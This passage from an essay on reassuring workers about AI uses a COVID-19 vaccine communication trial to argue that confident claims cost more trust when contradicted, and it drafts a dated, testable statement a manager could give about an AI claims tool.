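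How confidently someone gives the reassurance may matter too. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues tested this in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), a randomized trial with 328 British adults. It took place in November 2020, before the effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines was widely known. Participants imagined a government representative announcing a new vaccine on the news.

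Half of the participants read that the vaccine was 60% effective, would significantly reduce infections and would allow the government to lift restrictions. The others read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. All of them then imagined that, a week later, they had found the most reliable research, which put the effectiveness nearer to 40%.

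Before the contradiction, the two groups were about equally trusting and equally willing to get vaccinated. Afterward, trust and willingness fell in both groups, but each fell 0.34 standard deviations further among people who had heard the confident announcement. By the end, this group trusted the representative less than the other group did, also by 0.34 standard deviations, which would put its typical member at about the 37th percentile of the other group. The final gap in willingness was smaller, at 0.20 standard deviations, and could be due to chance.

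The vaguer announcement was also wrong, because 40% lies outside its range, but the nearest end of that range was off by 10 points, while the confident announcement was off by 20. The vaguer one may have damaged trust less because it expressed uncertainty or just because it was less wrong. The trial also changed the range, the explanation for it and words such as "hopefully" all at once, so we can't tell which of them protected trust.

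Only the part of the result about trust in the speaker clearly applies to AI as well. Bad news about the vaccine made it less attractive, but news that an AI tool can decide claims makes the tool more useful and the claims handler's job less secure. Batteux and colleagues also cite mixed findings from other fields. In a study of investors, people trusted forecasters less when the forecasters had not acknowledged uncertainty before being wrong, but a study of geological forecasts found no evidence of such a difference.

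People can also lose trust without changing what they do. In an experiment reported in *Interacting with fallible AI*, people worked with an AI that made errors for a while and then improved. Their performance with it and their self-reported reliance on it recovered, but their stated trust did not. Similarly, the claims handler might say she no longer believes her manager about AI but still sign up for the course he recommends.

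### Writing a reassurance that can expire

The manager could have avoided much of this trouble in 2024 by saying more than "AI cannot replace you." He might have written to his team:

> As of June 2024, our AI tool can tidy up letters but cannot decide a claim from a medical file. We gave it 20 files we had already settled, and it drafted a usable decision for one. The company has cut no claims jobs because of AI and has no plans to cut any this year. We will repeat the test every three months and whenever the supplier replaces the model. If the tool gets five or more files right, we will tell you within a week, and you should stop relying on this message.

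The claims handler can now tell whether the statement about the tool or the statement about jobs was wrong, because one can be false while the other is true. The manager also has less reason to avoid the test, because he was describing the tool as it was in June 2024, and a better model does not make that description false.

If the tool's true success rate is still 5%, it will get five or more of the 20 files right by luck, causing a false alarm, only about once in 400 tests. If the rate has risen to 60%, the test will almost never miss the improvement. At 30%, the test would detect the improvement about three times in four, and a later repeat would probably detect it if the first test did not. These figures assume that the 20 files resemble ordinary claims and that each draft succeeds or fails independently. The insurer could test less often if tests cost more or models change more slowly.

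Passing would mean that the old description was out of date and that the team should reassess the tool. The tool might still fail on 15 files out of 20, so a pass would not show that it could replace anyone.

Warnings would also benefit from separating predictions about what AI can do from predictions about jobs. Hinton could have predicted that AI would read a specific type of scan more accurately than radiologists by 2026, and said separately that hospitals might still need as many doctors. Medical students could then have followed the test results without abandoning radiology, and a shortage of radiologists in 2026 would not have seemed to settle how well AI reads scans.

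### What franker wording might cost

The longer statement would probably calm people less than the short one, because the claims handler would learn from it that the tool might pass the test and that the company has made plans only until the end of the year. Han, Scharnetzki and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty About the COVID-19 Pandemic*, describe *ambiguity aversion*, in which uncertainty makes people see more risk, feel distressed and put off decisions. Batteux and colleagues discuss an earlier vaccine study in which very uncertain wording lowered both trust and willingness to get vaccinated.

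Batteux and colleagues did not find that uncertain wording lowered willingness before the contradiction, but their estimate is consistent with a drop of up to about 0.2 standard deviations. The reassuring message that Arntz and colleagues tested lowered concern about unemployment by only 0.15 standard deviations. A frank statement could therefore lose as much reassurance as that whole message provided, and a trial the size of the Batteux one might not detect the loss.

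Frankness could slow adoption or speed it up. Mentioning possible job cuts may put people off AI, as the video about job losses did with managers. But learning what the tool does well may attract them, as similar news did with the German tax advisers. If frankness slows adoption, workers will also learn less from using the tool.

A careful statement can also fail because people do not understand it. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general. Of these, about 91% blamed communication they could not understand, and 61% felt that key information was missing. The respondents already had doubts, so their explanations do not prove what caused the skepticism. Still, an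 employer who adds many more qualifications to the message above might make it harder to understand and do more harm than good.

No known experiment has told some workers "AI cannot replace you," given others a dated statement with a test, and then upgraded the AI both groups use. Participants in the vaccine trial only imagined that a week had passed, whereas the claims handler would have to remember the message for two years. She might remember that the tool failed and forget the date, and a later correction might not fully remove the old belief. A notice after each quarterly test would remind her, but after seven notices that the tool has failed again, she may not open the eighth.
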